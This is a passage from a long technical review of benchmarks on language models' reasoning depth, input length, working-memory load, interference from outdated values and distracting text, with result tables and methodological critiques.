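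Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are in effect giving up. Simple oversight could also produce the drift, because a proof needs every branch to succeed, so overlooking a single fact makes the query look unprovable. A proof at depth 22 rests on about 3,200 facts, so a solver that overlooked one fact in a thousand would reject 96% of the provable queries. But the length of the responses fits giving up better than oversight. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, which is less than four tokens for each rule and fact in the deepest proofs. That is too few to write out the whole proof, and even the full 64,000 tokens would barely have been enough.

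### One program, questions of six depths

Accuracy fell as depth and input length rose together, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate the separate effects of depth and the logarithm of input length, controlling for each model's general ability. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a correct answer when a factor rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation in the data. For four open models, the coefficient was −1.48 for input length and −0.15 for depth, and the depth coefficient was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that input length caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

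However, depth and input length had a correlation of 0.97, so only about 6% of the variation in depth was independent of length. A regression separates two factors using cases where one is high and the other is not, and this dataset had hardly any. Small chance variations in the data can therefore shift almost the entire effect from one coefficient to the other.

Asking questions of different depths about the same program separates depth from input length. In the office policy, "Has Alice proved her identity?" has depth 0, "Is Alice verified?" has depth 2 and "May Alice use the HR portal?" has depth 4, but the prompts differ only in their last line. Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked twelve questions about each, one provable and one unprovable at each of six depths. Across these questions, depth and input length were practically uncorrelated. The coefficients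 for the same four models were −0.54 for input length and −0.36 for depth, both clearly significant.

| Depth of the question | Accuracy, each depth with its own programs | Median input in tokens | Accuracy, shared programs (median 2,604 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
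| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

In the last column, only depth changes while the programs stay the same, and accuracy falls by 17 points. The top row shows the effect of the extra text. Questions at depth 0 only require finding a fact or noticing that it is absent, but accuracy falls by 14 points when the prompt grows from 133 tokens to about 2,600. At depth 10 the two settings are almost the same test, and their scores are within two points of each other.

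Al-Negheimish and colleagues call the two effects comparable, which is fair for this dataset but hard to generalise. Input length varied only as much as it does among 50 programs of equal depth, so the coefficients don't show that doubling one factor has the same effect as doubling the other. Length also means different things at different depths, because most of the program is a distractor for a shallow question, whereas a longer program means a larger proof for the deepest ones. The four models did not include GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, the two strongest.

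Even when the prompt is held constant, a deeper question normally requires longer written reasoning. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned small models on logical statements, training some to write a proof before their verdict and others to give only the verdict. They tested both on statements with longer proofs than those in training. On the deepest kind of statement, the proof-writing models scored as much as 50 percentage points lower than the verdict-only models, and failure to finish was a serious problem. The proof-writing models had learned to imitate proofs from a fixed search procedure, so the result may not apply to models that learn their own way of reasoning.

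### Depth and length in natural texts

Deduction depth and input length can also be separated with less artificial material. *LooGLE v2* (2025) reports a test on computer code in which models had to trace chains of two to four function calls, while input length and format stayed the same. Accuracy fell with each extra call.

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about excerpts from 83 novels. Each question had one to four "hops", meaning passages that the reader must connect, and the excerpts were 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens long. The table shows average accuracy for some combinations of hop count and excerpt length, and for a check in which the models were given only the passages they needed.

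| Text in the prompt | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed passages only | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| 64,000 tokens | 86.4% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 73.5% | 68.9% |

Across the full grid, doubling the number of hops lowered scores by about six points, and doubling the excerpt lowered them by about five. But going from one hop to four lowered scores by only one point when the models saw just the needed passages, compared with nearly 13 points in a 64,000-token excerpt. Gupta and colleagues also dropped every question that any model missed when given only those passages. The models could therefore combine the passages, and the extra hops mainly added more passages to find. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

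Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measured finding and combining separately. Their benchmark, LURCH, has 6,550 questions from 17 existing collections. They cover financial reports, scientific articles, books, code and chat histories, with between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens of text per question. Three measures describe each question:

- Evidence scope is the share of the text that the answer rests on. If the answer needs two passages of 500 tokens in a report of 100,000, the scope is 1%. The median in LURCH is 0.66%.
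- Evidence dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first piece of evidence and the last. If one passage opens the report and the other is halfway through, dispersion is about 50%.
- Reasoning depth is the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. Working out which of two films came out first has a depth of two. Neither release date depends on the other, so the two lookups form one level and the comparison forms the second.

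Depth and input length had a correlation of −0.01 in LURCH, so a regression could separate their effects. Qin and colleagues tested four models and allowed for differences between models and between collections. Scores fell by 2.1 points when scope rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a collection. The same rise lowered scores by 1.7 points for input length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. They conclude that doubling depth lowers scores about as much as doubling input length. Adding two dependent steps to a two-step question would then lower scores about as much as adding 100,000 tokens to a 100,000-token text.

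Deduction depth hardly varied in some of the collections. In the nine where it varied enough to compare, greater depth lowered scores by 3.0 points and longer input lowered them by 2.1. Extra length lowered scores more when the evidence was dispersed (2.0 points) than when it was close together (1.1 points). The effect of length also appeared larger for questions that required deeper deductions, but that difference was too uncertain to establish an interaction between length and depth.

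This design is observational, because Qin and colleagues compared existing questions rather than turning two-step questions into four-step ones. Deeper questions may also involve harder arithmetic or longer answers, and the regression would attribute the effects of these to depth. It controls for the collection each question comes from, but not for differences between questions within a collection. For future work, Qin and colleagues propose an experiment that would keep a question and its evidence fixed while changing the text around them.

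The depth measure is also noisy. A language model drew the graph of steps for each question, and a second model found the same depth only 66% of the time. Such random errors usually make an association look weaker than it is. The selection of questions may have the same effect. If a question has no ready-made evidence notes, LURCH generally keeps it only if a model could answer it three times out of three from the evidence alone, which rules out many of the hardest deductions. Even so, depth, scope and dispersion leave much of the difficulty unexplained. Adding them to a regression that already included the collection, the model and input length reduced its prediction error by only 0.6%.

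Depth had a much larger effect in a test of coding agents, models that work on software over many rounds. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed features from web applications and asked nine agents to restore them by studying a working version whose code they couldn't see. Depth here is the number of missing features, each building on earlier ones. Average success fell from 83% with one missing feature to 23% with eight, while the typical prompt grew from 47,500 tokens to 107,500. Longer prompts can't be the main reason, because success fell about as far, from 83% to 24%, among runs with prompts of 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. This comparison is observational too, since the length of a prompt depended on what the agent had done so far.

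A run counted as a success only if every feature worked, so the success rate was bound to fall as the number of features grew. Claude Opus 5 restored single features 96% of the time. If eight repairs each succeeded independently at that rate, all eight would succeed 72% of the time, but Opus 5 managed 32%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, fell from 100% with one feature to 64% with eight. Either the later features are harder to restore or restoring several together makes each repair less reliable.

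### Near-perfect scores on chains of 128 steps

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) report a result in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* that seems to contradict all of this. They gave 16 open models chains of rules of the form "if A then B, if B then C", with random names, and asked whether the last claim was true. The longest chains had 128 rules. All seven instruction-tuned models, which answer briefly, solved every one of these, and seven of the nine reasoning models scored at least 95%. Islam and colleagues conclude that the depth of a linear chain is not the main constraint.

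The experiment had two more phases. In the distractor phase, the chain had four steps and the prompt contained up to 128 irrelevant rules. In the contradiction phase, a premise contradicted the chain. The correct answer was always "True" in the chain and distractor phases and always "Indeterminate" in the contradiction phase, so a program that printed "True" without reading the prompt would score 100% in the first two and 0% in the third.

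| | 128-step chain | Most distractors tested | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "True" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Seven instruction-tuned models | 100% | 80–100% | 0–0.3% |
| Nine reasoning models | 70–100% | 65–100% | 8–73% |

The instruction-tuned models come very close to this pattern, though they did not answer "True" every time. Three of them fell below 95% in the distractor phase, and Mistral Small gave the expected answer to one contradiction out of 320. Still, their perfect scores on the chains are no evidence that they followed the chains. Their output budget of 128 tokens left no room to write out 128 steps. Fixed answering habits are also common on simple logic questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that most of 29 models leaned towards "Yes" or "No" regardless of the question, and that only nine passed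 a basic test of competence.

The zeros on contradictions are also hard to interpret, because the prompt had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is a defensible answer.

The reasoning models provide better evidence, because most of them answered "Indeterminate" on many of the contradiction tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 73% of those tests right, and all 18 of the 128-step chains it finished within its output budget. But a model could get these scores by answering "True" unless something looked wrong, and nothing was wrong in any of the plain chains. If half of the chains lacked one rule, a model would have to check every link to know the answer. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs a balance of correct answers.

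Even if the high scores are genuine, they are compatible with the results on PROLONG, where the proofs branch. A PROLONG program of depth 10 has about 95 rules, fewer than the longest chain, yet the four open models averaged only 70% on such programs. A solver following a single chain needs only the latest conclusion to find the next rule, but in a branching proof it must also track the conditions it has yet to check at each level above, which can number a dozen or more at depth 10. Some rules also swap the order of the objects they relate, so the solver must track that order too. The branching proof therefore requires more working memory, even though it is less than a tenth as deep as the chain.

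The two benchmarks also differ in their models, their notation and their balance of answers, so the gap in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of branching. PROLONG's generator could be used to measure that effect, because with one condition per rule it would produce single chains in the same notation, with as many unprovable queries as provable ones. Those chains would also be deep while keeping the prompt short, which the test with shared programs could not do.

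## How much information a model can keep straight at once

A branching proof probably demands more working memory than a single chain, but PROLONG can't show how much load a model can bear, because its larger proofs also have longer prompts. Other researchers measure load more directly by keeping the prompt short or by leaving the model no room to write before it answers. According to *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs*, items in a prompt can interfere with one another when a model manipulates them, which is a reason to expect a limit even though the prompt stays available. The measured limit depends heavily on the task. Large models are usually good at looking up one of several fixed items, but they make far more errors when they must combine several changes to an item or pick out its latest value from many old ones.

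### Running totals without written steps

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models track changing numbers without writing out the steps. Each puzzle gives three people between 5 and 20 points, lists some updates in which people gain, lose or hand over points, and asks for one person's final total. In one puzzle, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol gives 2 points to Leo, who then loses 2 and then another 3. The puzzle asks for Leo's final total, which is 12 after going from 15 to 17 and back to 15.

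The main test had 60 puzzles with three, five or seven updates. The prompt asked for only the final number, responses were limited to 16 tokens, and a response counted as correct only if the right answer was the only whole number in it. The 18 models ranged from IBM's Granite-4.0-350M, with 350 million parameters, to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none ran in a reasoning mode.

The models solved 84.9% of separate problems that needed a single arithmetic step, but only 31.7% of the puzzles with three to seven updates. Every model did worse on the puzzles, including GPT-5.2, which did best and solved 56 out of 60. Accuracy kept falling as the number of updates grew, from 44.4% with three to 0.8% with 100, and with 50 or more no model solved more than two puzzles out of 20. Formatting doesn't explain the failures on the longest lists, because 329 of the 360 responses to puzzles with 100 updates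 contained exactly one number, and 326 of those numbers were wrong.

Many of the updates in a puzzle concern people other than the one the question asks about. In the main test, accuracy was 52% when one update affected that person, 32% with two, 22% with three and 18% with four or more. If each further update had lowered accuracy only as much as a single arithmetic step does, accuracy would have been 44% with two updates and 38% with three. Combining changes therefore seems harder than making the same changes one at a time, although puzzles with more relevant updates also tend to have longer lists.

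Accuracy rose to 88.0% when Hou and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and asked the models to think step by step, with the answer on the last line. Twelve of the 18 models then solved all 60 puzzles, so they could do the arithmetic, but most of them could not do several sums before writing the first number.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the single-step problems but none of the 60 puzzles, because it wrote out its working and hit the 16-token cap every time. With the same prompt and a 512-token cap, it gave several numbers in every response, despite the instruction to give only one, and the last number was always right.

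The table shows how many of the 60 puzzles seven of the models solved under four sets of conditions. The 512-token columns count the last number in the response as the answer, while the others require exactly one number.

| Model | Main test, 16 tokens | Reworded instructions, 16 tokens | Main prompt, 512 tokens | Request for written steps, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 57 | 56 | 60 |
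| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 55 | 51 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31 | 39 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 7 | 11 | 57 |
| Granite-4.0-350M | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 11 | 60 | 60 |
| All 18 models | 31.7% | 39.8% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a milder version of the same problem. When the instructions were reworded to ask more firmly for just a number, it solved 52 puzzles within 16 tokens, so its ability to answer without written steps is close to GPT-5.2's. Sonnet's ability is harder to estimate. On another set of 30 puzzles, it solved none with the original wording and 27 with a more casual one, again within 16 tokens, but those puzzles were easier because seven of them contained no update for the person asked about.

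Truncation accounts for only part of the gap between single steps and running totals. Four models (the two Claude models above, Falcon3-3B and Qwen3-4B) produced 199 of the 217 responses that hit the cap in the main test, and they account for nearly all of the gain from the larger budget. The other 14 models still solved 87% of the single-step problems but 39% of the puzzles.

### Holding a value and changing it

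Another experiment by Hou and colleagues separates holding values from updating them. The prompt lists twelve people's points and some updates, and the model must give the final totals for one, two or four of those people. In the tracking version, two updates affect each person whose total is requested. In the control version, the same updates affect other people, so the correct answers are the starting values.

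Llama-3.3-70B got 53 of 60 questions right in the control version and 4 of 60 in the tracking version. Both versions used lists of the same length and numbers of the same size, so the difference comes from having to apply the updates. GPT-5.2 got all 60 right in both. The 18 models averaged 38–52% on the control and 23–29% on tracking. These averages are low partly because several models again ran out of tokens.

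Asking about more people made little difference. Accuracy in the tracking version was 29% for one person and 23% for four. But a model that writes four answers in a row can work each one out separately, so this result doesn't show that it can hold four totals at once.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of update. The models answered 90% of the questions correctly when each update assigned somebody a new colour, location or status, but 34% when the same number of updates each added a meeting to a count or removed one. Tracking a count requires every change, while a question about a colour requires only the last assignment. The comparison is loose because one answer is a word and the other a number.

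It is also unclear whether models keep a running total. The order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect the result, so a model could wait for the question and then add up all of Leo's changes. Hou and colleagues cite evidence of this strategy from Tang and colleagues (2026), who examined three open models on a task about objects moving between boxes. The models appeared to gather the relevant information when they reached the question, instead of updating the state after each move. If that is typical, the load in these puzzles is the number of changes a model must combine at once, so it grows with each change to the person the question asks about.

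### How many pairs a model can look up

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, removed the updates. They gave models a list of K names, each with a task, then asked for the task of one name. There are 25 possible tasks, so a random guess is right 4% of the time.

Recall falls as K grows, and Ravulapalli and Chadha summarise the fall by the load at which a model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. If p(K) is the recall with K pairs and b is the chance level, the share of performance that remains is:

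r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (p(1) − b)

K50 is the number of pairs, K, at which a model's recall rate, r(K), drops to 50%, for example from 96% with a single pair.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured full recall curves for twelve models with up to 3 billion parameters and could determine K50 for eleven. K50 grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raises it by a factor of about 1.8. The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.25, because the eleven models come from only four families. The researchers also had not predicted the relationship before collecting the data.

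A coarser test covered 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters and recorded the smallest tested K at which recall fell below the halfway point. Here, size did not reliably help. The Pythia models, a series built to study the effects of scale, stayed almost flat:

| Pythia model | Pairs at which recall fell below halfway |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 6 |
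| 6.9 billion | 4 |
| 12 billion | 4 |

The Qwen2.5 models scored 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters, 10 at 1.5 billion, 24 (the test's maximum) at 3 billion, and 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for those with newer recipes. The two groups' scores overlap, and the groups differ in data, architecture and much else, so the comparison doesn't show what made the newer models better.

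The two measurements differ even for the same model. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, reached the halfway point at 10 pairs in the coarse test and at 38 on its full curve, although the definitions are nearly the same. The result evidently depends heavily on how the researchers ran each test, so K50 is safer for comparing models within one test than as a count of what a model can hold. Adding pairs also lengthens the prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

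### The halfway point and reliable recall

Someone who relies on a model usually needs it to be right far more than half of the time, and K50 can be a poor guide to that. Ravulapalli and Chadha fit an S-shaped curve to each model's results, with a steepness β. The load at which a share q of performance remains is then:

K_q = K50 × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

The fitted values of β ran from 0.5 to 1.8. Suppose one model has a K50 of 20 and a β of 1.8, while another has a K50 of 40 and a β of 1. The second model can handle twice as many pairs before its performance falls by half, but if 90% of performance must remain, the first can handle 5.9 pairs and the second only 4.4. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not observe such a reversal between real models, but it is a realistic possibility because models with a higher K50 tended to have shallower curves.

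The share q is also measured relative to a model's accuracy on a single pair, which was 92% to 99% for eleven of the twelve models and 59% for Pythia-160M. A model that recalls a single pair correctly 92% of the time can't reach 95% accuracy at any load, even if its K50 is high.

Tasks that need several values at once require even more accurate recall of each one. If a decision depends on 20 pairs and a model has a 99% chance of recalling each one correctly, it gets all 20 right between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on how often its errors occur together. If the errors are independent, the figure is 82%.

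### Old values that compete with the current one

Looking up a key's latest value becomes much harder for a model when the prompt also contains that key's earlier values. Psychologists call this interference of older information with newer information proactive interference. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun tested models on retrieving the latest values of up to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", each with between 3 and 400 values. At 400 values per key, the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to about zero.

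Accuracy also depended on how many keys the model had to report. In the experiment with constant input length, Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when reporting two of the 46 keys, but got fewer than 5% right when reporting all of them. This effect is much larger than the one Hou and colleagues found between one person and four, perhaps because each key had at least 125 values that the model could confuse.

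Longer values also reduced accuracy. With 20 updates per key, lengthening each value from one word to ten brought every model's accuracy below 40%. Wang and Sun infer that the number of updates, the number of keys and the length of the values all draw on one limited resource. The curves have similar shapes, but that is weak evidence for a common cause. A model has more opportunities to make a mistake in a longer value. If it copied each word correctly 91% of the time, it would get only 39% of ten-word values entirely right.

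When models answered incorrectly after few updates, they tended to give a value from just before the last one. A later version of *Unable to Forget* reports that, as updates accumulated, the wrong answers came from further back in the list and finally clustered on the earliest values. Telling models to forget all previous updates to a key raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates per key.

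Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, extended the test to 39 models, including GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 series. Using identical streams, they asked for either the first or the latest value in each of 46 categories. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with new information disrupting the old.

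When models got the latest value wrong, 56% of the errors were earlier values from the right category, as interference would predict. In another 42%, the model gave no value. These missing answers could have other causes, including refusals, so the drop to 3% probably overstates the effect of interference.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Chattaraj and Raj summarise accuracy across all loads in a score with a maximum of about 188:

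| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178 | 170 |
| GPT-5 | 186 | 99 |
| o3 | 186 | 76 |
| o1 | 186 | 22 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as good at finding the latest value as the first. OpenAI's o1 was among the best at finding the first value but among the worst at finding the latest, so a model can recall the prompt well and still be misled by old values. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* reports the same asymmetry in 2,000 dialogues that are more natural, where models with better recall were no better at ignoring interfering information.

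### Span, N-back and hidden-state tests

Studies that give models working-memory tests from psychology seem to conflict. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave models a wide range of classic tests and found that they exceeded typical human scores in most cases. But Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded that models lack anything like human working memory.

The two groups tested different abilities. In a simple span test, the subject repeats a list. A person must rely on memory once the list ends, but a model still has the list in its prompt, so a high score mainly shows that it can copy accurately. According to Hou and colleagues, Huang and colleagues examined whether a model can maintain something it has never written down, such as a hidden sequence of whole numbers. A model can easily pass the span test and fail this one. If it must silently pick a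 number and then answer questions about it, for example, no text records the choice, so its answers will be consistent only if the choice persists in its internal activations.

A high span is also a poor predictor of other abilities. De Langis and colleagues found no association between a model's working-memory capacity and its scores on problem-solving benchmarks or on other tests of executive function, the abilities people use to control attention and switch between tasks. They suggest that models have trouble suppressing automatic responses and adapting to changing information. The results on overwritten values are consistent with this.

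The comparison with people is less clear for overwritten values. *PI-LLM Bench*, the dataset page where the account giantfish-fly hosts Wang and Sun's test, puts human accuracy above 99% but shows no data. Nobody could remember the latest values of 46 keys from a stream of thousands of entries, so people presumably took a smaller version or were able to look back. The task is easy for people who have the text in front of them, and comparing models with them is fairer because a model has the text too.

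The N-back test has a longer history with language models. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024), Gong and Zhang proposed that the attention mechanism causes models' performance to decline at higher N. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) attributed part of the gap between models to weaker models misunderstanding or losing track of the instructions. More recent work points to interference. According to Gong's summary, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) that models' errors leaned towards recent letters and that their internal representations of different letters overlapped.

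### What size and training change

Larger models do better on most of these tests, but their advantage tends to shrink as the load rises. Gong measured N-back performance by sensitivity, which is zero for a model that can't tell matches from other letters. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, scored 4.28 at N = 1, while the median model scored 2.57. At N = 6 it scored 1.15, which was above the median of 0.52 but below the median at N = 1.

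The evidence is mixed on whether larger models handle overwritten values better. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, but the length of the context window made no difference. Size and window length together explained 26% of the variation between models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in recall of the first value but only 6% of the variation in recall of the latest, and concluded that adding parameters doesn't help with interference.

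That conclusion rests on doubtful numbers, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their models. Chattaraj and Raj enter GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, although the three scored 99, 109 and 21 on the latest value. The Llama models have published sizes and give a clearer picture:

| Model | Parameters | Score for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 1 |
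| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 57 |

Larger models did much better up to 70 billion parameters, but the largest model did no better than the one with 8 billion. The two 70-billion-parameter models differ by 13 points, so training matters as well.

Training may matter more than the transformer design. Wang and Sun suggest that transformers inherently have limited resistance to interference, and Chattaraj and Raj call the problem architectural. But when Gong trained very small transformers on the N-back task alone, those with two attention layers no longer did worse as N grew. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a transformer with 5 million parameters to recall pairs. It recalled between three and four, while their curve for general-purpose models predicts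 less than one at that size. They caution that the two figures measure different things and that the prediction lies far outside the tested range. Still, both experiments show that small transformers can learn these tasks, and the high score of Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a general-purpose model can largely resist interference from old values.

Ordinary chatbot training may not have this effect. OLMo-2-7B scored 16 pairs on the coarse recall test before and after each stage of that training, but the test has so few possible scores that it could easily miss a small change.

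The numbers from small models are not a reliable guide to current ones. If K50 kept growing at the same rate, a model with 300 billion parameters would have 44 times the K50 of one with 3 billion, but the Pythia results give little reason to trust that extrapolation. Small models also start to fail at fewer updates than current ones do. Without written steps, GPT-5.2 solved 93% of the puzzles with three to seven updates, compared with 18% for Llama-3.2-3B.

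Large models do get worse under heavier load. GPT-5.2 solved only 21 of the 140 puzzles with 10 to 100 updates. GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models date from 2025, and newer models may well manage longer lists. Newer models also normally write out their reasoning, and when they do, the limit applies to the work between one written result and the next. A model that records Leo's total after every update has to combine only two numbers at a time, whether the list has seven updates or a hundred.

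## Irrelevant text and the cost of a longer prompt

Writing out the reasoning reduces how much a model must combine at each step, but the model still has to find the relevant material in the prompt. Irrelevant text can make this harder by adding tokens, by adding competitors (text the model could mistake for what it needs), or by breaking up the order of the relevant material. In the hat puzzle, a paragraph about the weather would only add tokens, while updates about a second Ben in another town would add competitors. Sentences inserted between the relevant updates would break up their order, as would printing those updates out of sequence, which adds no tokens.

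Ordinary long prompts tend to add tokens, introduce competing text and disrupt the order of the material all at once. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from material in the prompt, most models solved 25–35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of material and only 5–10% of tasks with more than 32,000. Any of the three effects could explain the drop, and the longer tasks may also have been harder. Experiments that separate the effects find that competing text and disrupted order hurt performance a lot, while the evidence of harm from added tokens alone is clear mainly for small models from 2024.

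### One problem in five presentations

CogLoadBench keeps a problem fixed and changes only how the prompt presents it. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, by Arushi Gupta, Sheng Liu and James Zou, describes its three families of problems. In the context family, five statements describe a chain of changes from one invented substance to another, and the model must connect the first substance to the last. The maths family has word problems, such as how many tarts Julia has left. In the analogy family, the model uses examples to work out a rule, such as putting an exclamation mark in front of a code, and applies it to a new case.

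A prompt usually contains the target problem among several others and repeats the target question at the end. The benchmark varies five factors:

- Distractor quantity: up to 49 other problems surround the target.
- Distractor similarity: the other problems share the target's topic but need a different operation or rule.
- Task interference: the model must do something else as well, such as counting how often "the" appears.
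- Discontinuity: the statements appear out of order, either within each problem or mixed across all of them. Labels still show which problem each statement belongs to.
- Underspecification: a phrase such as "the latter" replaces a name, so the model must infer what it refers to.

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

| Change in presentation | Maths | Context | Analogy |
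|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 problem to 20 | 89.3 → 86.8 | 93.3 → 90.8 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| From 1 problem to 50 | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | not tested |
| From dissimilar to similar distractors | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| Counting task added | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Statements mixed across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| One element left to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

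Adding nineteen problems to the prompt barely affected accuracy in maths, where a model can ignore problems about other people. It halved accuracy in the analogy family, where every extra problem suggests another possible rule. Similar distractors reduced accuracy in maths and analogies for the same reason, but not in the context family, where the names in the question identify the right chain.

The analogy prompts list three permitted rules, so choosing one at random would be right a third of the time. With similar distractors, the models scored only 21%, which suggests that the distractors led them to the wrong rule. Part of this drop may come from ambiguity, because the published prompt template doesn't make clear which rule applies when all the examples are about places but follow different rules.

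Mixing the statements lowered maths scores by 34 points, more than twice as much as adding 49 problems did, even though it didn't lengthen the prompt. Replacing one name with a phrase like "the latter" lowered scores in the context family by 37 points. The models gave only a brief explanation before each answer, and a model that first wrote the statements out in order might recover much of the loss.

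### A load score from activations

Gupta, Liu and Zou also tried to detect a badly presented prompt before the model answers it. Their Extraneous Load Score uses 30 measurements of the model's activations as it processes the prompt. These cover how large and how concentrated the activations are, how much they change from layer to layer, and how well the representation of the context matches that of the question. For each model, they trained a small neural network to turn these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, using pairs of prompts that present the same problem with low and high load.

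On new problems, the score ranked a high-load prompt above a low-load one almost every time for quantity, interference and discontinuity, 92% of the time for similarity and 71% for underspecification, where 50% is chance. The result for quantity is unremarkable, because counting tokens works just as well.

The score does not simply track difficulty. When the researchers made the problems harder but kept the presentation the same, accuracy fell by 17 points in maths and 57 in analogies, but the score moved by only about 6% of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts, rising in maths and falling in analogies.

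The score may not measure a single quantity called load. When the researchers left one factor out of the training data and tested on it, the score reached 99% for quantity and 75% for discontinuity, but only 58% for similarity, 47% for underspecification and 46% for interference. Four example pairs of the missing factor raised the average over all five from 65% to 85%, so the measurements do contain useful information. But the score seems to combine several detectors, and it does poorly on underspecification, which caused one of the largest drops in the table.

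The researchers then used the score to steer two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, on questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They weakened the component of the activations that pointed towards high load. On average, this raised F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100, by 0.42 points, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 0.03. The largest gain was 1.76 points, in a setting where steering in a random direction raised F1 by 1.33. Irrelevant passages had lowered the same models' F1 by 14 to 29 points, so steering recovered very little of the loss.

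### How few competitors it takes

In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a model prompts made up of invented biographies. They kept the input length fixed and varied how often the other biographies mentioned the same kind of fact as the question, such as a hobby when the question asked for one person's hobby. The more often they did, the worse Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, the only model in this test, performed. The effect was stronger when the model had to calculate an age difference than when it only had to look up a fact.

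In a related test, Yang and colleagues replaced the surrounding biographies with unrelated essays, which made the facts easier to find. Accuracy was 7.9% lower among biographies than among essays when the model had to retrieve one fact, and 88.9% lower when it had to retrieve many. Benchmarks that hide facts in unrelated text can therefore make models look much better at handling long prompts than they are. The distractors in CogniLoad, the puzzle by Kaiser and colleagues with the U-shaped accuracy curve, are the harder kind, like the biographies, because they have the same form as relevant updates.

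A small share of passages that are on topic but lack the answer can cause most of the loss in accuracy. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, placed one passage containing the answer in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The rest was either filler, such as "The grass is green", or passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of these on-topic passages rose from zero to 10%, and only slightly after that. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total loss occurred by the time the share reached 10%.

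Gao and colleagues attribute this to attention, in which a token's share is proportional to the exponential of its score. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens in on-topic passages scored 5.83 higher than filler on average, so each drew about 340 times as much attention (e to the power 5.83). If 10% of the surrounding text is on topic, the competition for attention is 0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 1, or about 35 times what filler alone would produce. Raising the on-topic share from 10% to 100% increases that competition only about tenfold more, which fits the shape of the accuracy curve. However, accuracy got worse when they sharpened the model's attention to favour the highest-scoring text, possibly because the model had not trained with that setting.

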